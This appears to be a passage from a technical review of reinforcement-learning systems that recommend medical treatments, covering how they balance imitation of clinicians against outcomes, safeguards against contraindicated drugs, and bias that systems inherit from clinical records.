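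Wu, Li and colleagues instead vary the balance with the severity of illness. Their system learns from the value of the treatment clinicians gave next when a patient's SOFA score is below 5, and from the treatment with the highest estimated value when the score is 5 or above. They chose this split partly because earlier work found that mildly ill patients survived more often when their treatment was close to the clinicians' policy, but found no such pattern in severely ill patients. They also argue that the best treatment for severe sepsis is unsettled, so there is less expertise to copy.

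The switch made little difference to estimated survival, which was 97.81% with it and 97.49% without it, compared with 83.26% for clinicians. In 1,500 patients from a separate database, the figures were 95.83% with the switch and 94.62% without it. If the comparison with clinicians were right, better dosing of two drugs could prevent 87% of deaths, which is hard to believe. The survival figures come from the same kind of curve as SRL-RNN's mortality estimates. The more useful result is that the system with the switch recommended less vasopressor than a standard outcome-trained one, though still more than clinicians gave.

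Weights based on severity and on data density can conflict. The sickest patients are rarer and their treatment varies more, so a density-based weight would keep the system close to clinicians' decisions. The severity switch lets the system depart from those decisions for the same patients, for whom Gottesman and colleagues found that confounding led an algorithm to recommend minimal treatment. Disagreement among experts is a reason to look for better treatments, but it doesn't make the outcome data more reliable.

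Another problem with a sharp threshold is that one treatment decision can change how the system values the next. A high vasopressor dose alone brings the SOFA score to 4, and one more point from any other organ puts the patient on the outcome side of the threshold.

Other methods learn the balance. *Train Once, Get a Family* (2023) trains one model to act at any level of caution and a second to choose the level for each state. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts the weight during training, so one configuration works across many datasets. If these adjustments depend on value estimates, overestimating a treatment's value could weaken the constraint meant to keep the model from recommending it.

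The weight can also be chosen while the system is in use. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the user start from the existing behaviour and allow more departure step by step, stopping if results get worse. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a pool of policies with different levels of caution and selects among them as new experience arrives. In a hospital, a decline in survival may take hundreds of patients to detect. A clinician who can change the setting for each patient can also keep changing it until the advice matches a decision already made. A hospital would therefore need to test each setting it allows and record which one produced each recommendation.

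## Keeping out contraindicated treatments

Wang and colleagues trained SRL-RNN on doctors' prescriptions partly "to ensure safe actions". Their reasoning is that clinicians avoid dangerous treatments, so a policy that resembles theirs will avoid them too. This works if clinicians reliably avoid the treatment and the model's input includes the information that shows it is dangerous.

### Where agreement protects patients

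In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four fairly obvious hazards in sepsis treatment and counted how often clinicians' choices in MIMIC-III met each definition.

| Hazard | Time points with a patient at risk | Clinicians made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
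| Highest fluid dose despite signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| No fluid despite very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 53.8% |

An agreement term is effective at preventing the vasopressor overdose, because blood pressure is in the record and clinicians avoided the overdose 97.5% of the time. But when blood pressure is very low, the same term favours leaving the patient untreated, because clinicians did so more than half the time.

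Some of those choices may have been right. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and a brain injury can justify keeping blood pressure high. The records don't always include these reasons.

### How the protection fails

The model's input may omit the fact that makes a treatment dangerous. Suppose 5% of patients with an infection are allergic to penicillin. Doctors never give it to them, but give it to 84% of the others. If the input omits allergies, all these patients look the same, and the estimated clinician policy gives penicillin a probability of 80%. The agreement term then rewards giving penicillin to the allergic patients, although no doctor did so. The medication recommender in *SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) has this kind of gap. Its patient data consist only of diagnosis and procedure codes, so they don't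 include kidney test results.

Clinicians also prescribe contraindicated drugs. *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic* reports that 1.8 million people, 3.1% of registered patients, were at risk of potentially hazardous prescribing at some point in two years. Non-selective beta-blockers, for example, are heart drugs that can also narrow the airways, so guidelines advise against them for people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Yet Kuipers, Wensing and colleagues (2018) report in *Considerations of prescribers and pharmacists for the use of non‐selective β‐blockers* that an average Dutch community pharmacy supplies them to ten such patients a month.

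A contraindication can be too rare to noticeably affect an average. If a drug is lethal for one patient in 2,000, giving it to every such patient lowers an average agreement score by at most 0.0005. Data preparation can also remove the diagnosis that makes a drug dangerous. *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) keeps only the 2,000 most frequent diagnosis codes, so its model's input omits rarer conditions.

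Another problem is that overlap scores can penalize a harmless substitution more than the addition of a drug the patient is allergic to, as the ten-drug example showed.

Finally, a high outcome estimate can outweigh any finite penalty, as drug C's did at low weights in the three-drug example. Festor and colleagues saw this when they retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point deduction for each choice that fell under their four hazards. Survival scored +100 and death −100, so the deduction was equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. The original system had made 6% fewer hazardous choices than clinicians, and the retrained one made 12% fewer, but 18,929 remained. If the retrained system kept the original's patient groups, averaging within groups may be part of the reason. When only a tenth of the patients in a group have very low blood pressure, a 30-point penalty that applies only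 to them averages 3 points across the group.

Designers have several more direct safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Removes a treatment from the options | Misses dangers nobody wrote down and blocks justified exceptions |
| Limit on expected harm | Maximises benefit while average harm stays below a limit | Allows harm to fall on a few patients |
| Interaction penalty | Subtracts points for drugs that interact | Can be outweighed, and can remove drugs the patient needs |
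| Check of the finished policy | Looks for violations of stated properties | Finds only the violations someone thought to look for |
| Deferral | Sends doubtful cases to a clinician | Takes clinicians' time and misses confident errors |

### Removing treatments by rule

A hard rule changes the set of options instead of the score. If A(s) is the set of treatments that no rule forbids for a patient in state s, the policy chooses

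π(s) = the treatment a in A(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

No value estimate, however wrong, can bring a forbidden treatment back. Setting this up takes five steps:

1. Write each contraindication as a condition in the record and a list of treatments, such as "asthma: no non-selective beta-blockers".
2. Before each recommendation, check the patient's record and remove the forbidden treatments.
3. Apply the same rules in training, so that the maximum in the Q-learning formula covers only permitted treatments. Otherwise, a state can look promising because of a treatment the patient will never be allowed to have.
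4. Decide what to do when information is missing. An empty allergy field may mean that nobody asked.
5. If no treatment remains, refer the case to a clinician.

Rules need the right level of detail. Morales, Lipworth and colleagues (2017) note in *Respiratory effect of beta-blockers in people with asthma and cardiovascular disease* that guidelines disagree about using cardioselective beta-blockers, which act mainly on the heart, in people with both conditions. A rule against all beta-blockers in asthma would block a treatment that some doctors consider justified. A narrower rule works only if the system can tell cardioselective beta-blockers from other beta-blockers. It can't do this with SafeDrug's drug categories, which put both types under one code.

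A hospital can allow exceptions by letting a clinician override a rule and record the reason. But if the rules flag too much, clinicians start ignoring them. In intensive care, clinicians override about 90% of drug-interaction alerts, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, and 84% of those overrides appear appropriate because the alerts were minor. The same review describes a study of 9,887 patients in which high-risk drug combinations fell by 12–14% when hospitals showed only highly relevant alerts.

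Warnings about contraindicated treatments are also less effective than removing those treatments from the options. *Scaling-up a pharmacist-led information technology intervention (PINCER) to reduce hazardous prescribing* evaluated a programme in 343 general practices that searches records for hazardous prescriptions. Hazardous prescribing was 17% lower after six months, but prescribing of non-selective beta-blockers to people with asthma did not fall.

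### Limiting expected harm

Some harms are too uncertain for a yes-or-no rule. A drug may cause serious bleeding in 2% of patients and still be worth giving. *Constrained optimisation* lets the designer set a limit on average harm instead of choosing a weight for it. If J(π) is the expected benefit of a policy, C(π) its expected harm and d the limit, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

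The usual method combines the two in a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · [C(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the price of harm. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and adjust the policy to increase L.
2. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η · [C(π) − d]), where η is a small step size.

The penalty weight on harm, λ, rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it. Suppose drug A has a benefit of 0.60 and harms 1% of patients, drug B has a benefit of 0.70 and harms 5%, and the limit is 3%. At λ = 2.5 the drugs score equally, because 0.60 − 2.5 × 0.01 and 0.70 − 2.5 × 0.05 both equal 0.575. The best policy within the limit gives each drug to half the patients, for a benefit of 0.65 and harm in exactly 3%.

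That answer is mathematically correct but clinically strange, because it assigns different drugs to identical patients at random. An average limit also doesn't control which patients are harmed. With 10,000 patients and a limit of 1%, a policy may harm 100 people, who could be the only 100 with kidney failure. Setting a separate limit for each group protects only the groups the designer has identified. The harm estimate also comes from past records, so confounding can make a dangerous policy appear to meet the limit.

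### Penalising drug interactions

Medication recommendation systems propose a list of drugs for a hospital visit. Developers usually score the list by its overlap with what the doctor prescribed and don't measure how the patient fared. This score rewards only agreement, so safety requires a separate penalty, usually based on the *interaction rate*, the share of drug pairs on the list that a reference table marks as interacting.

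SafeDrug is an early example. Yang and colleagues found that 8.08% of the drug pairs doctors prescribed in MIMIC-III interacted, and warned that learning from these prescriptions could increase interactions. Two models trained without interaction data, logistic regression and a neural network called RETAIN, learned to combine drugs about as riskily as the doctors did, with interaction rates of 8.29% and 8.35%.

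SafeDrug adds this penalty to the prediction error:

L_ddi = Σ Dᵢⱼ · pᵢ · pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the model's probability of recommending drug i, and Dᵢⱼ is 1 if drugs i and j interact and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all pairs. The total loss is β · (prediction error) + (1 − β) · L_ddi, and β depends on the current interaction rate:

- If the rate is at or below a target γ, β = 1 and only the match with doctors counts.
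- If the rate is above γ, β = max(0, 1 − (rate − γ) / K), where K sets how strongly the system reacts.

With a target of 6%, a rate of 8% and K = 0.05, β is 0.6. As in the Lagrangian method, the weight on safety rises when the system exceeds its limit, but β depends only on the current excess, whereas λ accumulates over time.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each target:

| Target γ | Interaction rate | Drugs per visit | Overlap with doctors |
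|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73% | 13.8 | 0.420 |
| 2% | 2.54% | 17.6 | 0.474 |
| 4% | 3.81% | 18.9 | 0.508 |
| 6% | 5.89% | 19.9 | 0.521 |
| 8% | 7.22% | 20.8 | 0.525 |

Lowering the target from 8% to 4% nearly halves the interaction rate and reduces overlap only slightly. The strictest setting removes about seven drugs per visit, and neither measure shows whether the patient needed them.

The interaction rate is a rough measure of danger. SafeDrug's table marks 448 interacting pairs among 131 drug categories, or about 5% of all possible pairs. The 8.08% rate in doctors' prescriptions is higher than the rate from picking categories at random, probably because doctors combine some flagged drugs on purpose or because drugs often used together accumulate more reports of side effects. The table also treats lethal and mild interactions alike, and it contains no conflicts between a drug and a disease.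 Adding harmless drugs lowers the rate, because it is a share of pairs. One lethal pair is 2.2% of the pairs in a ten-drug list but only 0.5% in a twenty-drug list.

IngMamba, from an unfinished draft by Fan and colleagues, also checks interactions between active ingredients, which a table of drug classes can miss. Its interaction rate was 9.5%, compared with 18.8% for the model it builds on. But its loss also rewards any pair of drugs that doctors prescribed together at least once, so a single mistaken prescription is enough to make a dangerous pair count as plausible. If this reward and the class-level penalty have equal weights, the reward cancels the penalty. The class-level table keeps only the most frequently reported interactions, so it may miss a rare but fatal one.

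Counting each kind of unsafe treatment separately gives a clearer picture. *MedConsultBench* (2026) has one measure for drug interactions, which counts only those labelled major or contraindicated, and another for conflicts with the patient's condition, such as giving anti-inflammatory painkillers to someone with advanced kidney disease.

### RES-MR

In *RES-MR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a single safety limit is too strict for robust patients and too loose for frail ones. Their language model reads diagnosis codes, procedure codes and clinical notes, including allergies, then writes out its reasoning followed by a list of drugs. They first train it to imitate explanations that GPT-5 wrote to connect each patient's record to the doctor's actual prescription. They then use reinforcement learning with a safety limit for each patient.

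The limit, called the *risk boundary*, takes four steps to calculate:

1. Look up the patient's conditions in a medical database, and list the drugs it links to them as indicated or contraindicated.
2. Use a separate neural network to represent each drug's risks as a list of numbers, and average these over the contraindicated drugs to get a profile of what the patient should avoid.
3. Score every drug by how closely its risks resemble that profile. The maximum is 1.
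4. Set the boundary B at the 90th percentile of the scores of drugs the patient has taken before.

The boundary is based on the idea that drugs a patient has already taken under medical supervision show how much risk that patient can tolerate. But the records show only that someone prescribed the drugs. For a patient with fewer than ten past drugs, the boundary is the score of the riskiest one. Suppose a patient's five past drugs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the last because new kidney disease now makes that drug contraindicated. The boundary is then 0.7, so another unsuitable drug scoring 0.65 incurs no boundary penalty. A past prescribing error loosens the boundary in the same way.

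The reward combines benefit and safety:

R = (1 − ρ) · Rₑ − ρ · Rₛ

- The benefit Rₑ is the overlap with the doctor's prescription, plus a bonus for drugs that resemble those indicated for the patient.
- The safety cost Rₛ is the interaction rate, plus the average amount by which the drugs' risk scores exceed B.

Each of the four parts of the reward has its own weight. An invented drug name or a badly formatted answer gets −100, but a real drug that is dangerous for the patient gets only the ordinary safety penalty.

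Averaging makes that penalty small. Suppose the doctor and the system each list 15 drugs, with seven in common. If the system replaces one of its other eight drugs with a dangerous one that the doctor prescribed, the overlap rises from 0.30 to 0.36. If that drug exceeds the boundary by 0.3, the average excess rises by only 0.02. With equal weights, copying the doctor's mistake raises the reward unless the drug also causes enough interactions to offset the gain.

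The weight ρ is meant to delay strict safety constraints until the model is accurate. Its formula is ρ = sigmoid(average overlap − τ), where the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ starts at 0.2 and rises during training. With τ at 0.2, ρ is already 0.45 when the overlap is zero and only 0.52 at the system's final test overlap of 0.28, so the formula as printed hardly delays the constraints. It can also weaken them later in training, because ρ falls as τ rises if the overlap stays the same.

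*Reward clipping* is meant to stop a high benefit from hiding a safety violation. For each patient, the system writes four answers, whose rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The limits on each reward depend on the riskiest drug in the answer:

| Riskiest drug | Lowest reward allowed | Highest reward allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the boundary | μ − σ | μ + 2σ |
| At or above the boundary | μ − 2σ | μ + σ |

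Suppose the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and only the answer with 6 is unsafe. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so clipping lowers the 6 to 4.87 and raises the 1 to 1.13. The unsafe answer still has the highest reward. Training then uses each reward's distance from the new mean, in standard deviations. Clipping reduces this distance for the unsafe answer only from 1.60 to 1.52, so the system still learns to prefer it.

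Wang and colleagues tested RES-MR on MIMIC-III against 13 other methods, including these three:

| Method | Overlap with doctors | Interaction rate | Boundary violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | 0.221 | 10.5% | 0.148 |
| MoleRec | 0.245 | 10.4% | 0.140 |
| FLAME | 0.260 | 12.9% | 0.137 |
| RES-MR | 0.280 | 10.3% | 0.127 |

RES-MR matches doctors best, but its interaction rate is only about 0.1 percentage points below that of MoleRec, an older system. The violation score uses the same risk scores and boundaries as the training reward, so it is not independent evidence of safety. On MIMIC-IV, RES-MR again matched doctors best, with an overlap of 0.253 compared with FLAME's 0.240. Three evaluators with medical or pharmaceutical training compared recommendations for 50 patients without knowing which system produced them. They preferred RES-MR's for both effectiveness and safety.

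Removing parts of the system shows where its safety comes from:

| Version | Overlap with doctors | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.280 | 10.3% |
| No clipping | 0.269 | 10.9% |
| No indication bonus or risk boundary | 0.271 | 11.0% |
| Fixed balance of benefit and safety | 0.270 | 13.2% |
| No overlap or interaction terms | 0.263 | 13.9% |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.267 | 15.1% |

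Training by imitation alone gave an interaction rate of 15.1%, and the reinforcement stage cut it by about a third while improving agreement with doctors. The plain overlap and interaction terms contributed much more than the personal boundary or the clipping. The fixed balance did worse than the small changes in ρ would suggest, so it may have used different weights. Very heavy safety penalties made overlap collapse because the model avoided risk by not prescribing.

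One of the published examples also shows why a blanket ban on drug interactions would be wrong. After surgery, RES-MR recommends neostigmine to reverse a muscle relaxant, together with glycopyrronium. The two drugs have opposing effects, but anaesthetists combine them because glycopyrronium stops neostigmine from slowing the heart too much.

### Checking a finished policy

A hospital can also test a trained policy against a list of things it must never do, or must do only rarely. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, did this with *model checking*, which calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. The model was ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, with 716 patient states and the usual 25 treatments. The analysis went as follows:

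1. Label the states with clinical conditions, such as a SOFA score in the highest quarter.
2. Calculate the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. Survival ranged from 63.3% to 87.5%, and even the best policy for avoiding severe organ failure left 44.3% of patients with it at some point.
3. Train a policy. It reached 87.5% survival, the highest possible in the model.
4. Keep only the transitions that occur under this policy, and calculate the probability of events of interest. For example, 54.1% of patients at some point received the highest fluid dose without a vasopressor, and 10.3% received the highest dose of both.
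5. Remove or shuffle one input at a time to see what drives the decisions.

The last step showed that in 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a weakness that was not visible in the survival figure.

These probabilities are exact for the model but not for patients. If confounding makes a harmful treatment look good in the records, the treatment will look good in the model too. During training, Gross used a *shield*, a filter that replaces unsafe actions. The shield had no list of contraindications. It defined the safe action as the one with the highest survival probability in the model, so it could replace a safe treatment with a dangerous one that the model overrated. Model checking also can't account for allergies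 if the model's states don't record them. Gross warns that results from this benchmark should not guide treatment.

Published criteria can supply the properties to check in prescriptions. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) describes a system called SEMPA and tests its recommendations against two sets of rules for prescribing to older patients. Compared with RETAIN, SEMPA made 61% fewer recommendations that one set, the Beers criteria, flags as potentially inappropriate. The other set includes a list of drugs that patients with certain conditions should receive, and SEMPA recommended these 34% more often. Checking for omissions matters because a system can avoid every drug interaction by leaving out necessary drugs.

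### Deferring to a clinician

Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026) combine several of these safeguards in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*. Their system uses a *digital twin*, a model that simulates how a particular patient would respond to treatment. The system considers only treatments that clinicians would choose with an estimated probability above a threshold, checks its recommendations against rules, and refers a case to an expert when its five value models disagree.

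They tested it on simulated patients and on records of 587 people with ovarian cancer. The rules for simulated patients covered vital signs and drug contraindications. The rules for ovarian cancer required a valid cancer stage and tumour status, an age between 18 and 90, and a reasonable level of daily functioning. None of these ovarian cancer rules depends on the treatment, so they cannot separate contraindicated drugs from safe ones. The most common treatments included platinum drugs, some of which can damage the kidneys, but the listed patient data included no measure of kidney function.

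Every method in the comparison followed the rules 100% of the time, including one whose estimated benefit on the ovarian data was 1.58, compared with 33.26 for the new system. Perfect compliance with such rules is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe.

The system referred 13.1% of simulated cases and 39.9% of ovarian cases. In these experiments, a model trained beforehand on outcomes, rather than a clinician, supplied the feedback on referrals, so the results show how often the system would refer cases but not whether a clinician's help would prevent harm. Disagreement between models is also a poor warning of missing information, because five models trained on records that omit allergies can all recommend the same dangerous drug with high confidence.

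In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses for them, and then saw recommendations that the doctor believed came from an AI system. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases where they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

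In practice, unsafe advice should be much rarer than one case in three. If 1% of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and 2,871 safe ones, and 17 unsafe ones would get through unless a second opinion caught them. More could get through, because the unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme and, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, probably easier to spot. The doctors had also examined each patient and chosen their own doses before seeing the advice, so a hospital that shows the recommendation first can't assume that its doctors will catch as many errors.

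## What a system inherits from the clinicians it copies

Hard rules remove treatments known to be unsafe. Among the remaining treatments, the agreement term favours whatever clinicians usually chose, whether or not it was best for the patient.

### Why imitation is not enough

Weisenthal makes a general argument against relying on imitation. It starts from what the patient needs, which is the policy with the highest expected benefit:

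π* = the policy π that maximises E[U]

U is the patient's *utility*, which covers side effects as well as benefits and depends on how much the patient minds each of them. The average is over what would happen if the patient got the treatment, which may differ from what happened to the people who did get it. Imitation solves another problem:

π̂ = the policy π that minimises KL(π ‖ π_c)

U does not appear in the second formula. In Weisenthal's example, clinicians in one community prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A system that copies them will do the same, whether or not the patients later have heart attacks. If nobody in the community knows how to treat a disease, the system won't learn how to either.

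Adding an outcome term brings U back, which someone must then estimate. The most reliable estimates come from experiments on patients, which ethics limits. Hospital records are plentiful, but it is impossible to tell from the records alone whether confounding has distorted the estimates. Weisenthal concludes that the main obstacle to automated treatment advice is the ethics of experimentation, not technology.

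This shows that agreement cannot replace outcomes, but it may still be useful as a second term in the reward. Weisenthal considers some imitation important because departing from standard practice can cause problems. How much imitation helps depends on how good the copied decisions were and on what the clinicians knew that isn't in the records.

### Habits in the records

Medical practice can change after a training set is collected. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied patients with low blood pressure, using MIMIC-III stays from 2008 onwards. They identified 19 situations in which clinicians chose different treatments. The clinicians' most common choice included a vasopressor in 10 of these situations, whereas policies trained on outcomes recommended a vasopressor in only 7 or 8. Zhang and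 colleagues find the lighter treatment plausible, because recent studies suggest that intensive-care doctors overuse fluids and because the field has moved towards less treatment. Rewarding agreement with the clinicians in these records would shift the system's recommendations back towards heavier treatment.

Outcome data do not establish which clinician habits are outdated, though. Perera and colleagues trained Smart Imitator on data from sepsis patients at the same hospital, and it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

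In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) note that American sepsis guidelines changed in 2016, four years after the MIMIC-III records end. To detect changes in practice, they propose training a model to copy care under one guideline, applying it to patients treated under another, and measuring how far its predictions are from the actual treatment. A hospital could run the same check on its own recent patients before adopting a system trained on old records. Retraining on newer records would help, but once clinicians use the system, those records partly reflect its own advice.

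A system that copies clinicians can also inherit their local customs. In one of the 19 situations, patients had borderline low blood pressure but mostly unremarkable measurements otherwise. The Boston doctors tended to give vasopressors, while two of the three learned policies advised no treatment. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) notes that many intensive-care units have no specific protocol for low blood pressure. Doctors elsewhere may therefore tolerate such a reading. Rewarding agreement with the Boston doctors would push the system toward recommending vasopressors in those hospitals too.

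A treatment decision that was right for one patient can be wrong when a system copies it for another. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors withdraw treatments that only prolong life. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* warns that models learn to copy this withdrawal. One model lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, which contradicts the guidelines. This was probably because many patients with very high lactate were dying, and the model could not distinguish those who had moved to comfort care from the others. The study detected the fault by changing a patient's measurements and checking whether the recommended dose moved in the direction the guidelines require. A second model, with several safeguards against confounding and overestimated values, passed this test.

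The agreement term can also suppress a better treatment that few clinicians use. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, clinicians assessed a patient for whom guidelines recommended immediate referral to the emergency department. They chose referral in 22% of responses when the patient was a white man and in 14% when she was a Black woman. An agreement score based on these responses would give the recommended treatment at most 0.22.

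### Unequal treatment

The clinicians in that experiment assessed both patients' conditions with equal accuracy, so the gap between 22% and 14% arose when they chose the treatment. Jeong and colleagues cite a similar disparity in intensive care, where severely ill women are less likely than men to receive life support such as mechanical ventilation. A system trained on such decisions can learn the same disparity.

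Leaving race out of the input does not prevent this. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) tested it with real nursing notes and an invented treatment:

1. The researchers took notes on 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults from MIMIC and removed every explicit mention of race.
2. They randomly gave half of the patients a condition that called for treatment, so that it was equally common in both groups.
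3. They simulated doctors who treated eligible white patients more often than eligible Black patients.
4. They trained a model to predict the treatment from the notes and the condition, then compared its recommendations for the two groups.

A 10-point racial gap in the simulated doctors' decisions produced a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced a gap of nearly 10 points. The model inherited only about a third of the disparity because it could not infer race perfectly. If doctors treated 80% of one group and 50% of another equally sized group, a model with no information about race would predict 65% for both.

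The clues to a patient's race are hard to remove from the notes. A separate model that guessed race from the notes scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and still scored 0.73 without the 25 most predictive features. "Husband", for example, appeared more often in notes about married white women than in notes about married Black women. When 42 physicians read a sample of the notes, they guessed the patient's race correctly only 54% of the time, so a clinician who reviews the system's advice is unlikely to notice that it depends on race.

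A system that always recommends clinicians' most common decision can widen a gap in treatment between groups. If clinicians treat 55% of one group and 45% of another, and the notes identify each patient's group, the system would recommend treatment for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

Following a common standard could make care more equal if disparities come from departures from that standard. Bovenzi and colleagues examined this possibility in 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They inferred a reward from clinicians' decisions, discarded the half of the patients whose care fell furthest short of the best treatment under that reward, and inferred a consensus reward from the rest. Among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients stood to gain more than white patients from treatment that followed the consensus. In this group, patients on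 Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, also stood to gain more than those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. The researchers found no such differences in sepsis, possibly because its treatment guidelines are clearer.

The difference between Black and white patients was only 0.0098, on a scale where the reward for a state runs from −1 to 1. Because the reward comes from the consensus itself, the result suggests that Black patients' care departed more from usual practice, but not that following the consensus would save more of them.

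Outcome terms can also create inequality. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, warn that a policy trained to maximise total benefit may give the effective treatments mostly to one group. They adjust the records before training, aiming to give each patient the same decision they would have received if they had belonged to another group. In data from a digital programme to reduce opioid misuse, the adjustment made access to counselling much fairer.

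*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a separate safety threshold for each group. Its system had a similar estimated value to behaviour cloning, which copies existing practice, and better fairness measures. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* reports that an outcome-trained system also did better on fairness than existing practice, with 12 percentage points fewer acute care events.

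A simple test for a finished system is to change only the demographic details in a patient's record and see whether the advice changes. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a study that did this with language models, some of which changed their advice on tests and treatment. The test must also cover indirect clues to demographics in the notes, or it will miss the problem described in *Write It Like You See It*.

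### What clinicians know that the records omit

The main argument for copying clinicians is that they see the patient. They notice confusion or cold skin, hear what the patient wants, and know whether the family has agreed to surgery. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says researchers often overlook that recorded data can lack such information. Weisenthal writes that a medical note, as a legal document, should in theory fully justify the treatment, but many do not. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had not followed the advice of the researchers' system. They found general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for specific choices.

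The choice of treatment may therefore be the only evidence of what the doctor saw. If doctors keep giving a drug that looks harmful in the records, they may have a good reason, and an agreement term in the reward would reflect that reason.

An invented example shows when this works. A drug adds 10 percentage points to every patient's chance of survival. Half the cases are severe and half are mild, but the record doesn't show which are which. Doctors can tell, and they give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

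| | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 20 (100%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 68 (68%) | 100 | 82 (82%) |

The drug helps everyone, but it looks harmful in the bottom row because most of the treated patients were severely ill. A system trained only on outcomes withholds the drug, and 70% of patients survive, compared with 75% under the doctors' own decisions and 80% if everyone got the drug.

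The agreement term does not correct the error. Doctors gave the drug to half of the patients, so both options have an agreement score of 0.5:

- Drug: (1 − w) · 0.68 + w · 0.5
- No drug: (1 − w) · 0.82 + w · 0.5

Withholding the drug scores higher at every weight below 1, and the two options tie at 1. A divergence penalty does slightly better because it produces probabilities instead of a single choice. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the drug to 20% of patients, and 72% survive. As β grows, the share of patients given the drug approaches 50% and survival approaches 75%.

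The doctors' knowledge of severity affected which patients they treated, but the record shows only the overall share. Whether that share helps depends on how often they gave the drug:

| Doctors treat | Overall share treated | Observed survival, drug and no drug | Effect of the agreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of severe, 60% of mild | 77.5% | 75.5% and 85.6% | Corrects the error when w is above 0.155 |
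| 80% of severe, 20% of mild | 50% | 68% and 82% | None |
| 50% of severe, 10% of mild | 30% | 66.7% and 75.7% | Reinforces the error |

The agreement term protects patients from this kind of confounding when the right treatment is also the usual one, but it adds to the bias against the right treatment if doctors reserve it for a minority of patients.

A system that copies clinicians can give the drug to the right share of patients and still lose the benefit of choosing who gets it. Suppose the drug raises survival by 20 percentage points in severe cases and has no effect in mild ones. The doctors, who give it mostly to severe cases, achieve 78% survival, while a system that gives it to a random half of patients achieves 75%.

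More informative records make the agreement term more useful. Suppose the record also shows whether each patient got the drug yesterday. Assume that doctors prescribed it at the same rates then as today, and that survival depends only on today's treatment. Of the 100 patients treated yesterday, 80 are severe cases, and doctors treat 68 of the 100 again today. The drug still looks harmful in this group, with 62% survival against 70% without it. But agreement now favours the drug by 0.68 to 0.32, so the system recommends it when w is above 0.18. In the group that went untreated yesterday, agreement favours withholding it. Overall survival rises from 70% to 75%, the same as under the doctors. Recording severity would raise survival further, because the drug would then look better for both severe and non-severe cases, and an outcome-only system would give it to everyone.

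### Learning from the better decisions

One response to these problems is to copy only good decisions or give them more weight. Smart Imitator does this by labelling some decisions as poor and learning a reward that ranks the others above them. Perera and colleagues tested it on sepsis and type 2 diabetes. For sepsis, they report 19,711 patient trajectories in the abstract but describe 12,305 patients from MIMIC-IV in the text. The diabetes data have 7,234 trajectories from 1,601 patients at a Singapore hospital between 2011 and 2018.

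For diabetes, a decision counts as poor if fasting glucose and HbA1c both rise afterwards. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months, and the goal is a level below 7%.

| Estimated result | Clinicians | Best earlier method | Smart Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, sepsis | 21.36% | 14.76% | 11.87% |
| HbA1c of 7% or more at the end of treatment, diabetes | 73.57% | 66.35% | 58.22% |

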